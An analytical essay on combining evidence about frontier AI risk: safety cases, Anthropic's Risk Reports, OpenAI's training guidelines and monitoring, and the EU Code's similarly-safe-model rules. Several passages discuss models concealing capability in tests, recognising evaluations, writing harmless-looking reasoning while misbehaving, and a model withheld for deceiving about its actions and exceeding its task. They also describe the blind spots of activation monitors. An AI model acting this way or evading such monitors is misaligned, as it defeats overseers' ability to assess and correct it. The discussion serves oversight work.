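Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, shows why overlap between pieces of evidence is a problem. It uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a finding if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio below 1 counts against the claim, and a ratio of 1 means the finding isn't evidence either way.

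The figures in this example are invented. Before any testing, an analyst puts the chance that a model gives criminals serious uplift at 10%. A capability test then finds nothing alarming. That result would occur 27% of the time if the model gave serious uplift and 90% of the time if it were harmless, so the likelihood ratio is 0.27 ÷ 0.90, or 0.3. A panel of experts also gives a reassuring assessment. Panels do so for 40% of dangerous models and 80% of harmless ones, a ratio of 0.5.

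To combine the findings, the analyst converts the 10% probability into odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111, and multiplies the odds by each likelihood ratio. The analyst then converts the resulting odds back into a probability by dividing them by one plus the odds.

| Evidence (invented figures) | Odds | Probability of serious uplift |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.111 | 10% |
| Test only | 0.033 | 3.2% |
| Test and panel, independent | 0.017 | 1.6% |
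| Test and panel, but the panel only repeats the test | 0.033 | 3.2% |

The panel adds nothing if its members based their view solely on the test results. The calculation requires the two findings to be independent, meaning that the test result would not help predict the panel's view if we already knew whether the model was dangerous. Most real cases fall between these two. If the panel read the results but also drew on its own knowledge, its ratio might be 0.8 after the analyst accounts for the test, and the probability would be 2.6%.

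A weakness shared by all the tests also limits what more testing can achieve. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that a dangerous model would hide its ability in all of them. However many tests come back clean, the likelihood ratio for all the results together cannot fall below 0.1, so the probability that the model is dangerous stays at about 1.1% or higher. A single finding from real use with a likelihood ratio of 0.5 would roughly halve that probability, as long as concealment in tests could not affect the finding.

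Nobody has a record of how often dangerous frontier models pass a given test, so analysts have to estimate these ratios by judgement. The calculation is still useful because it requires them to state how much each finding adds to the others.

### Safety cases

Developers can use a safety case to show how their evidence fits together. Safety-critical industries used these structured arguments long before AI developers did, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, which includes training and fine-tuning, as well as to deploy.

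The argument begins with a main claim, which the developer divides into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. For the office assistant in the ransomware example, the main claim might be that releasing it will cause no more than an acceptable amount of damage. The smaller claims could look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What could make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot write ransomware that gets past a small firm's defences | Capability evaluations | Poor elicitation |
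| The model did its best in those evaluations | Fine-tuning and examination of its internals | Concealment that the examiners do not recognise |
| The filter stops most harmful requests | Tests of safeguards, then monitoring after release | A new jailbreak |
| The remaining damage is below the company's limit | A risk model | An attack route that nobody listed |

The risk model also helps the developer choose which claims to make.

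The same evidence can make a stronger or weaker case depending on how the claims connect. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the developer is wrong about the model's inability to write ransomware and a 20% chance that it is wrong about the filter, and that these errors are independent. If either the inability or the filter would be enough to keep the damage acceptable, the case fails only when the developer is wrong about both, which happens 2% of the time. If the case needs both, it fails 28% of the time.

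In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, will place six people in the company for four months to study whether models could covertly work against their developers. Apollo will assess whether training rewarded such subversion, whether strong evaluations and red-teaming bring it out, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

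If a model could plan subversion without leaving readable reasoning, clean evaluations and usage logs would both be weaker evidence. A review of the training rewards would lose less value, since it examines what the developer encouraged and doesn't depend on what the model wrote.

### Evidence from a model's internals

Examining a model's internals can catch what behavioural tests miss, such as the unspoken test awareness that Heidari and colleagues looked for.

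OpenAI already uses this kind of evidence in monitoring, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It runs activation classifiers, which are programs that check a model's internal activity for concerning patterns at every token (a word or part of a word) the model produces. The classifiers pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. For likely breaches of critical security boundaries, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that the system adds 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors.

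Goodfire, another of OpenAI's outside assessors, specialises in interpretability, the study of how a model's internal activity produces its behaviour. It will analyse model internals to monitor and debug training runs.

Evidence from a model's internals is only partly independent of behavioural tests. Developers commonly train classifiers on examples of bad behaviour that people have already recognised, so a classifier can miss the same unfamiliar behaviour that the testers missed. The meaning of a signal can also be unclear, as it was in the study by Heidari and colleagues. For now, this evidence is more useful for questioning a reassuring test result than for replacing the test. When a classifier flags a problem, testers have a specific reason to look again, but it may flag nothing only because nobody knew what to look for.

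### When methods disagree

If the expert panel in the worked example had instead been alarmed, with a likelihood ratio of 3, the probability of serious uplift would be 9.1%, close to its starting value. An analyst who reported only that figure would hide that one of the two methods had probably given a misleading result.

When two methods give conflicting results, the analyst should first check that both address the same claim, then look for the cause of the conflict. More detailed records sometimes resolve it. In the laboratory trial, for example, participants' notebooks helped resolve a conflict about the DNA assembly task.

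If the conflict remains, the safety margin that the EU Code of Practice requires should reflect it. Suppose a company accepts at most a 1% annual chance of some harm, and two credible methods estimate that chance at 0.2% and 2%. The ordinary average is 1.1%, which is over the limit. The geometric mean, which analysts often use for figures that differ by large factors, is about 0.6%, which is under it. The company could therefore put the risk above or below its limit by choosing how to average.

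A better approach is to make the margin at least as large as the disagreement that investigation has not explained. The company would then use the higher estimate, 2%, until someone found a fault in it, or reduce the risk until that estimate fell below 1%. It would also need to allow for changes after the decision, such as better scaffolding.

Always acting on the most alarming result would be a poor rule. If each method gives a false alarm for 10% of harmless models, six independent methods will give at least one false alarm for 47% of them. The rule would therefore give developers a reason to use fewer methods. The margin should instead depend on what remains unexplained after an investigation of the alarm.

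### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic has published the most extensive attempts to weigh such evidence, beginning with a trial run in 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) reviewed the capabilities, behaviour and safeguards of Claude Opus 4. They judged that there was a very low, but not fully negligible, risk that the model's own misaligned actions would contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic published an internal review and an independent review by METR alongside the report.

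In February 2026, Anthropic issued its first Risk Report under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. The report covered several kinds of catastrophic risk, considering both what the models could do and the measures in place to control them. One section addressed the danger that AI could automate research and development (R&D), including AI research.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* shows that tests contributed little to that section's conclusion, because Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

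METR found several faults in the survey. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as someone who put it near zero. Five respondents initially gave higher answers, and Anthropic contacted them before reporting that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR expected Anthropic to correct the statement. The 16 answers are also not fully independent evidence, because the respondents worked for the same company and answered the same questionnaire, which described the capabilities as ones "we don't expect to see".

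Two further steps rested on judgement. Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for other fields, which METR thought was probably right but needed an explicit argument. Anthropic also considered the absence of full automation enough to judge the risk low. METR was unsure, because AI that carried out all the experiments while people chose the direction could still speed up progress enormously.

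METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, though it would probably have disagreed based on the original report's evidence alone. It drew on its own evaluations and on the months since the model's release, when nobody credibly reported that it had automated a dangerous field of research. These two kinds of evidence fail in different ways. Poor elicitation could make both METR's and Anthropic's tests underestimate the model, but the public had spent months finding out what it could do. Public reports would miss a company that kept its success secret, but such a success would require a model far more capable than METR's tests suggested.

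Anthropic's later documents draw on a wider range of evidence. The *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, for example, covers usage patterns, experience with earlier models, monitoring of training, and the model's ability to keep secrets. A model that is bad at keeping secrets is less able to mislead analysts who use the other methods, so testing this ability affects how far they can trust the other evidence.

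Anthropic published its second Risk Report in August 2026. According to a blogger's reading of it, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It kept automated R&D at "low", but less confidently, because the model had become too capable for Anthropic's best task-based tests.

In the August report, Anthropic also admitted a problem that affected the February one. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, contractors exchanged that many messages with Anthropic's models over eleven months without the filters. Anthropic downgraded its February verdict as a result. No evaluation of the model would have revealed the problem, because the fault lay in how the company ran its safeguards, but a check of the company's own logs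 might have.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

OpenAI has started to apply the idea earlier, before a model is finished. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training rewards it for success. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines don't cover internal use or public release, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out.

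OpenAI describes what a case should contain but does not apply this to a particular model, so there is no overall risk verdict to check. The tests in such a case would include alignment evaluations, worst-case stress tests, and attempts by partly trained models to break out of their test environments. Other evidence would come from reviews of training data, live monitoring, and investigations of past incidents.

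Much of the rest depends on judgement. Staff would set out in advance how a run might go wrong, and the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would have to approve it. Someone would also have to decide whether the list of remaining risks was complete.

One of the guidelines, from OpenAI, is that the automated graders used in training should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that the evidence stays independent. If the graders rewarded harmless-looking reasoning, the model might learn to write it while behaving badly. Monitors and evaluations that rely on the reasoning would then miss the bad behaviour.

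In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz writes that fully following the guidelines would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of current practice, but he doubts that this would be an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries about the reliance on listing known risks. He would also count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it, which would give analysts many more events to learn from.

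OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment, and more on alignment and system-level controls after release. At each stage, the company judges whether the combined protections are sufficient.

Tests mattered more in OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was more deceptive about its own actions than its predecessor and more inclined to go beyond its task without asking. A bad result like this is much easier to act on than a good one, because one serious fault can justify holding a model back, while releasing it requires confidence that the tests have not missed one.

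### The charge of unwarranted confidence

Critics think companies claim more confidence than this evidence allows. Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five company frameworks, dating from December 2023 to March 2025, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. They wrote it in 2025 for a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) series that presents its authors' own views. They complain that companies list the dangers they can foresee, guard against those, and assume that everything else is safe enough to leave out. None of the five companies stated how much remaining risk it would accept or how it would estimate that risk.

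Collman and colleagues show how companies confuse their assessments with the facts by adding the missing words to the companies' sentences. They insert "we believe" into Anthropic's statement that its standard safeguards are appropriate for all its current models, and "we assess to" into Google DeepMind's description of measures for models that pose severe risks. They also point to a contradiction in Anthropic's policy, which promised a compelling case that no threat left unevaluated was substantial. The same policy left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because Anthropic did not understand the danger well enough.

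Collman and colleagues want each company to estimate the chance that it has failed to anticipate, detect, or control a dangerous capability. They accept guesses, as long as the company revises them, and they note that NASA often publishes its estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure and the levels of risk at which it would stop.

The best reply is that a safety framework is a set of rules for action, and a company can act cautiously without a probability. Several developers did so in 2025 by strengthening safeguards as a precaution. A figure for dangers nobody has imagined would also be largely invented, so false precision would be at its worst. Collman and colleagues anticipate part of this, since they want companies to publish numbers so that other people can dispute them.

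The reply answers the demand for precise figures, but not the complaint about what companies leave out. Suppose a safety case puts a risk at 0.1%. If there is a 5% chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and the risk would be 4% in that case, the overall risk is about 0.3%, and about two-thirds of that comes from the possible flaw. Nobody could defend the 5% with much confidence, but leaving it out has the same effect as setting it to zero. Anthropic's missing filters were a flaw of this type that went unnoticed for eleven months.

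Companies have answered some of the criticism since 2025. Anthropic now gives an overall verdict on each risk it covers, and OpenAI's guidelines include checking whether the account of remaining risk is complete. But others still find the approach inadequate. David Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier launches at OpenAI before he resigned. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* reports his view that current tests cannot guarantee safe behaviour after deployment, and that AI companies need layers of redundancy like those at nuclear plants and busy airports.

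### More evidence, more room to choose

A developer with more kinds of evidence also has more opportunity to report only the favorable results. The capability test in the worked example was reassuring for 27% of dangerous models and 90% of harmless ones. With six independent methods that were equally accurate, a developer would get at least one reassuring result for a dangerous model 85% of the time, and for a harmless model almost always. If the developer published only its most reassuring result, the likelihood ratio would be about 0.85 instead of 0.3. A reader who initially put the probability that the model is dangerous at 10% should then lower it only to 8.6%.

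This can happen without dishonesty, because people check unwelcome results more carefully than welcome ones. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured the five staff it contacted about the survey. But Anthropic followed up only the answers that implied higher risk, so errors that understated the risk would have gone uncorrected.

One remedy is to set the criteria before seeing the results. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes the usual form: if a model has a certain capability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place or delay the model until they are ready. However, a burdensome commitment gives the developer a reason to deny that the model has the capability. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* cites this as one of the justifications for replacing Anthropic's earlier policy, which could have required a pause if a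 model crossed a threshold.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, defends the new version in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, saying that some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that the new policy's fundamental principle is flexibility. A developer could keep some of that flexibility but limit its discretion by stating, before testing, which methods it will use and how far each possible result would change its risk estimate, and then publishing every result.

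Publishing the reasoning lets outsiders check the argument, as METR did with the staff survey, but it is less effective at exposing omissions. After reading the August report, Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was moderately reassured, provided Anthropic was not "silently omitting the worst of it". Shared rules about what to disclose would help. OpenAI has called for international standards that include common definitions of high-quality evidence, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

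Outside reviewers can look for omissions if they have enough access and independence. During METR's review of the February report, Anthropic had the right to veto publication but did not use it, and it made no redactions. METR wants Anthropic to have only the right to make redactions in future. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the company's directors, the power to request external reviews and approve the choice of reviewers.

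Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is more specific about what OpenAI can withhold. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish what OpenAI employees say in discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Mowshowitz considers Apollo's access weaker than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

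## When one model can serve as the reference for another

A developer that has gathered all this evidence about one model will not want to start again for the next. It can argue by comparison instead. Suppose the company behind the office assistant has found its model's ransomware risk acceptable, and a few weeks later finishes a cheaper model. The argument runs:

1. The reference model's risk is acceptable.
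2. The new model does not differ from it in any way that matters to that risk.
3. Therefore, the new model's risk is acceptable.

Comparing a new model with a reference model avoids some of the hardest estimates in risk analysis. Analysts don't need to know how many criminals will try to misuse the new model, as long as it attracts about as many as the reference model and helps them no more.

The second premise has to cover the model's surroundings as well as the model. In the earlier invented example, the same model caused 400 times as much expected loss in a public service as in a company assistant. Surroundings also change over time. If criminals have learned to bypass a filter since the developer assessed the reference model, that assessment understates the risk of a new model with the same filter.

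Which differences matter depends on why the reference model's risk is acceptable. If the reference model cannot write working ransomware, a small gain in coding skill in the new model might matter a great deal. If it can, and only a filter keeps the risk low, the analyst must check that the filter works as well on the new model. If the developer accepted the risk because only vetted customers had access, that reasoning would not justify releasing even an identical model to the public. Analysts need to record these reasons along with the verdict so that they can compare the next model.

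Doubts about the two premises also add up. If an analyst is 90% sure that the reference model's risk is acceptable, and 90% sure that the new model is no riskier if that is true, the argument supports only 81% confidence that the new model's risk is acceptable.

### The cost of assessing every version

The EU Code of Practice suggests a minimum of 20 business days for testing a model. At that minimum, a team that tested six versions a year one after another would need 120 business days, about half the working year. Some evidence, such as the $1.9 million laboratory trial, is too expensive to gather for every version.

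The Code does not require a developer to repeat parts of a model's earlier assessment that are still appropriate. It also lets the developer rely on a comparison with a different model, under rules that Samwald and colleagues set out in an appendix.

Commission guidelines, quoted in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), treat everything a developer builds from one large pre-training run (the first and largest stage of training) as the same model. For comparisons, however, the Code uses "model" to mean a single version. A version with new tools or weaker safeguards therefore does not gain another version's status just because the two share a name.

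### The conditions in the EU Code

The developer makes the comparison separately for each risk, so a new model might qualify for reduced assessment on biological risk but not on cyberattacks. The Code requires every provider to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

A model can be a safe reference model for a given risk if it meets three conditions:

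1. It went on the market before the publication of the Code's safety chapter on 10 July 2025. Alternatively, its developer has completed a full assessment and found the risks acceptable, and the European AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, has received its Model Report. This report describes the model, its risks and the reasons for releasing it.
2. The developer making the comparison has sufficient visibility into the reference model's architecture, capabilities, propensities, affordances and safety measures. The Code assumes this for a developer's own models. It also assumes it for any other model if the developer has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the weights.
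3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is unacceptable.

The new model is then a similarly safe or safer model if it meets three more:

1. After identifying the new model's risks, the developer does not reasonably foresee any materially different scenario leading to the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on all relevant light-weight benchmarks, which must be at least state of the art. The developer may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
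3. The developer knows of no difference in the models' characteristics that it could reasonably foresee materially increasing the risk, and there are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is materially higher.

When developers judge their visibility into the reference model, the benchmark scores and the known differences between the models, they must include a safety margin wide enough to allow for measurement errors and missing information about the reference model. The Code does not require a margin for the judgement about scenarios, although a missing scenario could undermine all the other judgements.

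If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another that meets the conditions or to complete whatever it had skipped for the new model.

### The duties that fall away

| Duty | Other models under the Code | Similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|---|
| Independent external evaluation before release | Required, unless the developer searches and finds no qualified evaluator | Not required for that risk |
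| Free access for outside evaluators after release | Required | Not required for that risk |
| Updated Model Report every six months | Required for the developer's most capable models, with some exceptions | Not required if the model qualifies for every identified risk |
| Published summary of the Model Report | Required where necessary to assess or reduce risk | Not required |
| Explanation to the AI Office of how both models meet the conditions | Does not apply | Required |

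A developer whose models all qualify also need not publish a summary of its safety framework.

None of these explicit exemptions covers the developer's own evaluations, risk modelling or risk estimates. The Code refers to "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment and says scrutiny should be proportionate to risk, so a developer could argue for lighter internal work too. But the clearest reductions come from removing outside evaluators and public disclosure, the checks most likely to expose a wrong judgement of similarity.

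Soon after the Code appeared, CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, argued that the Code's limits on publication significantly reduce public scrutiny of developers' safety practices. The AI Office still receives the developer's reasons, so some outside scrutiny remains, but the public depends on the regulator's ability to check them.

The exemption from publishing a summary is also ambiguous. A model can qualify for one risk but not another, and the Code does not specify whether it must qualify for all of them before the developer can withhold the summary. In its template for a hypothetical developer, METR takes the narrower view that the company may reduce transparency only for the risks where it has established similarity.

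METR made the template stricter during 2025. In the August version, a developer "may" run lighter evaluations on a similar model, use less external evaluation and simplify its reporting. In the November version, the developer "will still" run the lighter evaluations and monitor for unexpected behaviour. METR also added that the developer will apply its full framework if the finding of similarity fails for a reason other than a change in the reference model's status, without mentioning a six-month period for doing so. METR does not present any of this as a recommendation, and says it does not believe the template would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

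### What the rule is for

Siméon Campos, founder of SaferAI, the organisation behind the cyberattack models discussed earlier, explains the rule with an example in *The EU Code of Practice* (Campos, 2025). He imagines a company that trains the large, medium and small models of Anthropic's Claude family (Opus, Sonnet and Haiku) at the same time. If the company can show that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet and Haiku, it has very little left to do for the two smaller models and can put most of its effort into Opus.

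Campos presents this as one of several ways the Code concentrates on the frontier. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations of computation. The chairs and vice-chairs who wrote the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* say in an accompanying statement that they drafted it for about 5 to 15 providers. They warn that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. Without a way to reduce the work on weaker models, both developers and the AI Office would have less time for the most dangerous ones.

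This is a good reason for such a rule. However, Campos's summary gives developers more leeway than the Code itself, which does not explicitly exempt Haiku and Sonnet from internal evaluation.

### References that nobody fully assessed

A model that was on the market before 10 July 2025 can serve as a reference without a full assessment under the Code. This weakens the first premise, because the developer is partly assuming that the reference model's risk is acceptable.

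These models included some of the most advanced on the EU market at the time. The chairs' statement gives OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples. METR notes that Anthropic, as a precaution, had treated Claude Opus 4 as a model that might have reached the company's biological threshold, and had strengthened its safeguards to match. Anthropic could still propose Claude Opus 4 as a safe reference for biological risk, provided it had no reasonable grounds to think the remaining risk was unacceptable.

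The practical case for the exception is that people had already used these models for weeks or months, which provides some evidence about common harms but very little about rare catastrophes. The exception doesn't apply to a new frontier model that outscores every model from early 2025. It is most useful for small, cheap models that have caught up with older large ones. A developer who relies on it should at least check whether the older model's record comes from a time when fewer people knew how to misuse that model.

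The Code is also generous in assuming that developers have enough visibility into their own models. A company with access to a model's weights and training records may still not know how its safeguards are operating, as Anthropic's missing filters showed.

Chaining comparisons would make a weak first premise worse, because the second model would serve as the reference for the third without anyone having fully assessed either. The Code seems to prevent this by requiring that a recent model go through the full assessment, with no parts skipped, before it can become a reference. A developer might reply that it completed every part that applied to its model. If the AI Office accepted that reply, small increases in risk could add up over successive releases.

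### Light benchmarks

The benchmark condition makes the comparison easy, but its value depends on whether the tests measure the capability behind the risk. For example, a developer that used only the Shanghai AI Lab's cybersecurity questions would have judged two models almost equal, even though they performed very differently in simulated attacks.

Contaminated benchmarks can make a reference model look more capable than a new model when it is actually less capable. Suppose the reference model scores 80%, but ten of those points come from answers it memorised in training. A new model that scores 78% without having seen the answers would appear slightly weaker, even though it is more capable. Benchmarks also cannot distinguish between two models that both score close to 100%.

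The Code reduces these problems by requiring developers to run the benchmarks under its general rules for evaluations. Those rules call for open-ended testing, which might reveal a capability that the benchmarks do not cover. They also require developers to match the elicitation that relevant attackers could achieve, so developers must try carefully to get the model's best performance even though the benchmarks are "light-weight".

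It is unclear how small a difference must be to count as negligible, and the Code leaves this statistical question to developers. The allowance for minor gains is even harder to apply. To decide that a capability gain does not materially increase the risk, a developer needs some idea of how capability affects risk, which comparing the models was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Differences that nobody looked for

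A developer can meet the condition of "no known differences" either by searching hard and finding nothing or by barely searching. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model differs from its reference in a way that materially raises the risk. Suppose also that a thorough check would find such a difference, if it exists, 80% of the time, and a cursory check 10% of the time. If neither check raises false alarms, finding nothing lowers the chance of such a difference to about 5% after the thorough check, but only to about 18% after the cursory one.

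The rule therefore gives a developer some reason not to look for differences in risk. Samwald and colleagues limit this incentive by including differences that the developer could "reasonably" foresee, and by requiring a wider margin where information is missing. A company that avoided an obvious test would struggle to defend its position. But the Code does not say how hard a developer must look, and the checks it removes include external evaluators, who would have less reason to ignore such differences.

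To address this, developers could list the differences they searched for and how likely each check was to find a difference if one existed. The justification they already send to the AI Office would be a good place for this.

The condition on scenarios has a similar weakness. A team that uses the same list of scenarios for both models will probably find no new ones. Before July 2026, few lists would have included hundreds of test agents sharing messages and attacking another company. A developer comparing two such agents might have concluded that neither raised an unfamiliar scenario when both did.

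Later evidence can correct some of these mistakes. The Code lists a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model as a possible reason to update a Model Report, so such an event involving the reference model can count against the new one. A developer that concludes the new model's own risk is unacceptable must still act on that during the six-month period, for example by restricting or withdrawing the model.

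### A smaller model from the same family

Campos's example is the strongest case for the rule because the developer knows both models well and the models probably share much of their training data. The smaller model also usually scores lower, but lower scores do not always mean lower risk.

Suppose the large model writes working ransomware in 10% of attempts at €10 each, while the small one succeeds in 4% of attempts at €1 each. With €1,000, a criminal could make 100 attempts with the large model and expect 10 successes, or make 1,000 attempts with the small one and expect 40. The small model would pass the benchmark condition and still be more useful to a criminal who can cheaply tell which attempts worked.

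The Code's list of risk sources includes speed and the ability to run many copies in parallel, so a developer should consider both under the third condition. The developer should also test the small model's safeguards directly, because training that teaches a large model to refuse harmful requests may work less well on a small one, and the benchmark scores would not show this.

### The same model with different safeguards

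Developers sometimes offer one underlying model with different sets of safeguards, as Anthropic does with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Since comparisons under the Code are between single versions, it matters which version is the reference for the other.

If the more protected version is the reference, the less protected one will normally fail the third condition for any risk that the missing safeguards control. It could still qualify for other risks. For instance, removing a filter for biological questions may not change the risk from cyberattacks.

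A new model with the same abilities as the reference model and more protection can still pose more risk if more people can use it. The developer may have accepted the risk of the less protected version because only a few vetted organisations had access to it. The new version might be open to millions of people, some of whom will look for ways past its safeguards. The developer must then show that the added protection makes up for the wider access, which requires evidence about both.

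Refusals can hide capability, so testers should compare the two versions with their safeguards switched off and then assess the safeguards separately. With the safeguards off, the two versions would get nearly identical scores.

### More computing time or new tools

Having the same weights as an earlier version doesn't show that a new version is equally safe if the new version can do more with them. Project Naptime made GPT-4 Turbo more capable by giving it better tools. Extra computing time can have a similar effect. A model with a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has an 88% chance of solving it at least once in 20 attempts, if the attempts are independent.

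The Code lists additional tools and increased computing time as examples of changes that may require a new Model Report. If the change materially undermines the reasons for accepting the risk, the developer must complete a full assessment before it offers the changed model, and could not rely instead on an old benchmark score measured without the new tools.

Reduced assessment may still be reasonable for risks that the change does not affect. For example, connecting the office assistant to a mailbox would let it send phishing messages itself, which creates a new route to a cyberattack. The connection would probably have much less effect on whether someone could make a chemical weapon.

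Other companies can also add tools, without the original developer's involvement. Under the Code, developers should consider the software into which others may integrate a model, as far as they can reasonably foresee it. A developer comparing two versions should therefore ask which is easier to build into an autonomous agent, even if it plans to release both as chat assistants.

### Equal capability and worse behaviour

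Two models can have the same capabilities but differ in how likely they are to deceive their users or exceed their instructions. A comparison based only on capability would have missed the deceptiveness that contributed to OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra.

The Code's wording allows developers to include propensity tests among the benchmarks, whereas METR's template refers only to "capability benchmarks". Under either text, a known difference in propensity can disqualify the new model, but such a difference is hard to find with light testing. If a model behaves dangerously in one conversation out of 1,000, 500 test conversations have a 61% chance of containing no example. At that rate, a service that handles a million conversations a month would produce about 1,000 dangerous ones.

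For loss of control, where propensity matters most, a light comparison between models is therefore weak support for a reduced assessment. Running more of the same tests would not help much if the model recognised them as tests.

### Another company's model

Few developers could use a rival's model as a safe reference. They would rarely have the weights and training details of a closed model, so they could not show that they had enough visibility into it.

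A model with public weights is a better candidate, but downloading the weights does not show what data the developer used for training or how the developer tested the safeguards. If the model appeared after 10 July 2025, it also needs a completed assessment and a Model Report filed with the AI Office. The Code's separate exemption from security duties, for models less capable than one with public weights, has no such requirements.

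Even a well-documented model from another company would be a poor reference if it were acceptable only because of something the new developer lacked, such as a large team that monitors misuse. The rule is therefore useful mainly for comparing models from the same company. CSET describes it as a comparison with "other models already on the EU market", which is broader than the rule's text.

### Guidance and enforcement

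The Commission does not appear to have published guidance on how to apply these conditions, and no signatory appears to have announced that it has relied on them. Some may have relied on them without announcing it, because a company would explain its reasoning in a Model Report to the AI Office, and the same status would exempt it from publishing a summary.

The Signatory Taskforce is the natural place to agree on an interpretation. The AI Office chairs it, and the European Commission says it exists to help signatories apply the Code coherently. At its meeting on 17 July 2026, the Taskforce's safety discussion covered how to learn from a model's use after release and what a developer may do when a competitor releases a potentially unsafe system. CADE's summary of the meeting, *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), does not mention similarly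 safe models.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026. They include requesting information, obtaining access to models and ordering recalls. To check a claim that two models are similar, the AI Office could start with the developer's written justification and ask for a large random sample of the test inputs and outputs behind it. With access to both models, it could also run a harder test than the developer chose. Following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance with the AI Act, so a developer that had met every condition on paper might still have to defend its judgement that the models are similar.

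## Measuring how far two models differ

Under the EU Code, a new model must not outscore its reference model by more than a negligible margin of error. A developer therefore has to measure how far apart the two models are and decide how much difference matters. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), written for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, examines when a modified model has changed enough to count as a new one under the AI Act. Whether the model has become riskier is a different question, but both questions require a measure of change.

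Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish direct measures, which compare how two models behave in tests, from proxies, such as the computing power used to turn one model into the other. Proxies are usually faster and cheaper. They set no numerical threshold for either kind of measure because they regard that as mainly a policy choice.

### Capability profiles

A capability profile gives a model's level in each of several broad abilities. Analysts grade test tasks by how much they demand of each ability, then estimate the model's levels from its share of correct answers at each grade of difficulty. To compare two models, Pacchiardi and colleagues propose adding up the absolute differences in level across four abilities. An alternative is to use only the largest difference.

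| Invented levels | Ability 1 | Ability 2 | Ability 3 | Ability 4 | Sum of differences from old model | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | – | – |
| Version A | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Version B | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Version C | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The sum of the absolute differences is the same for all three versions, although Version A improved slightly at everything and Version B improved a lot at only the first ability. The largest single difference distinguishes Version A from Version B, but not Version B from Version C, which got worse at the first ability. If a harm depends on that ability, Version B could be much more dangerous than the old model and Version C less dangerous. A risk analyst should therefore keep the level of each ability and the direction of each change, and not rely on a single distance.

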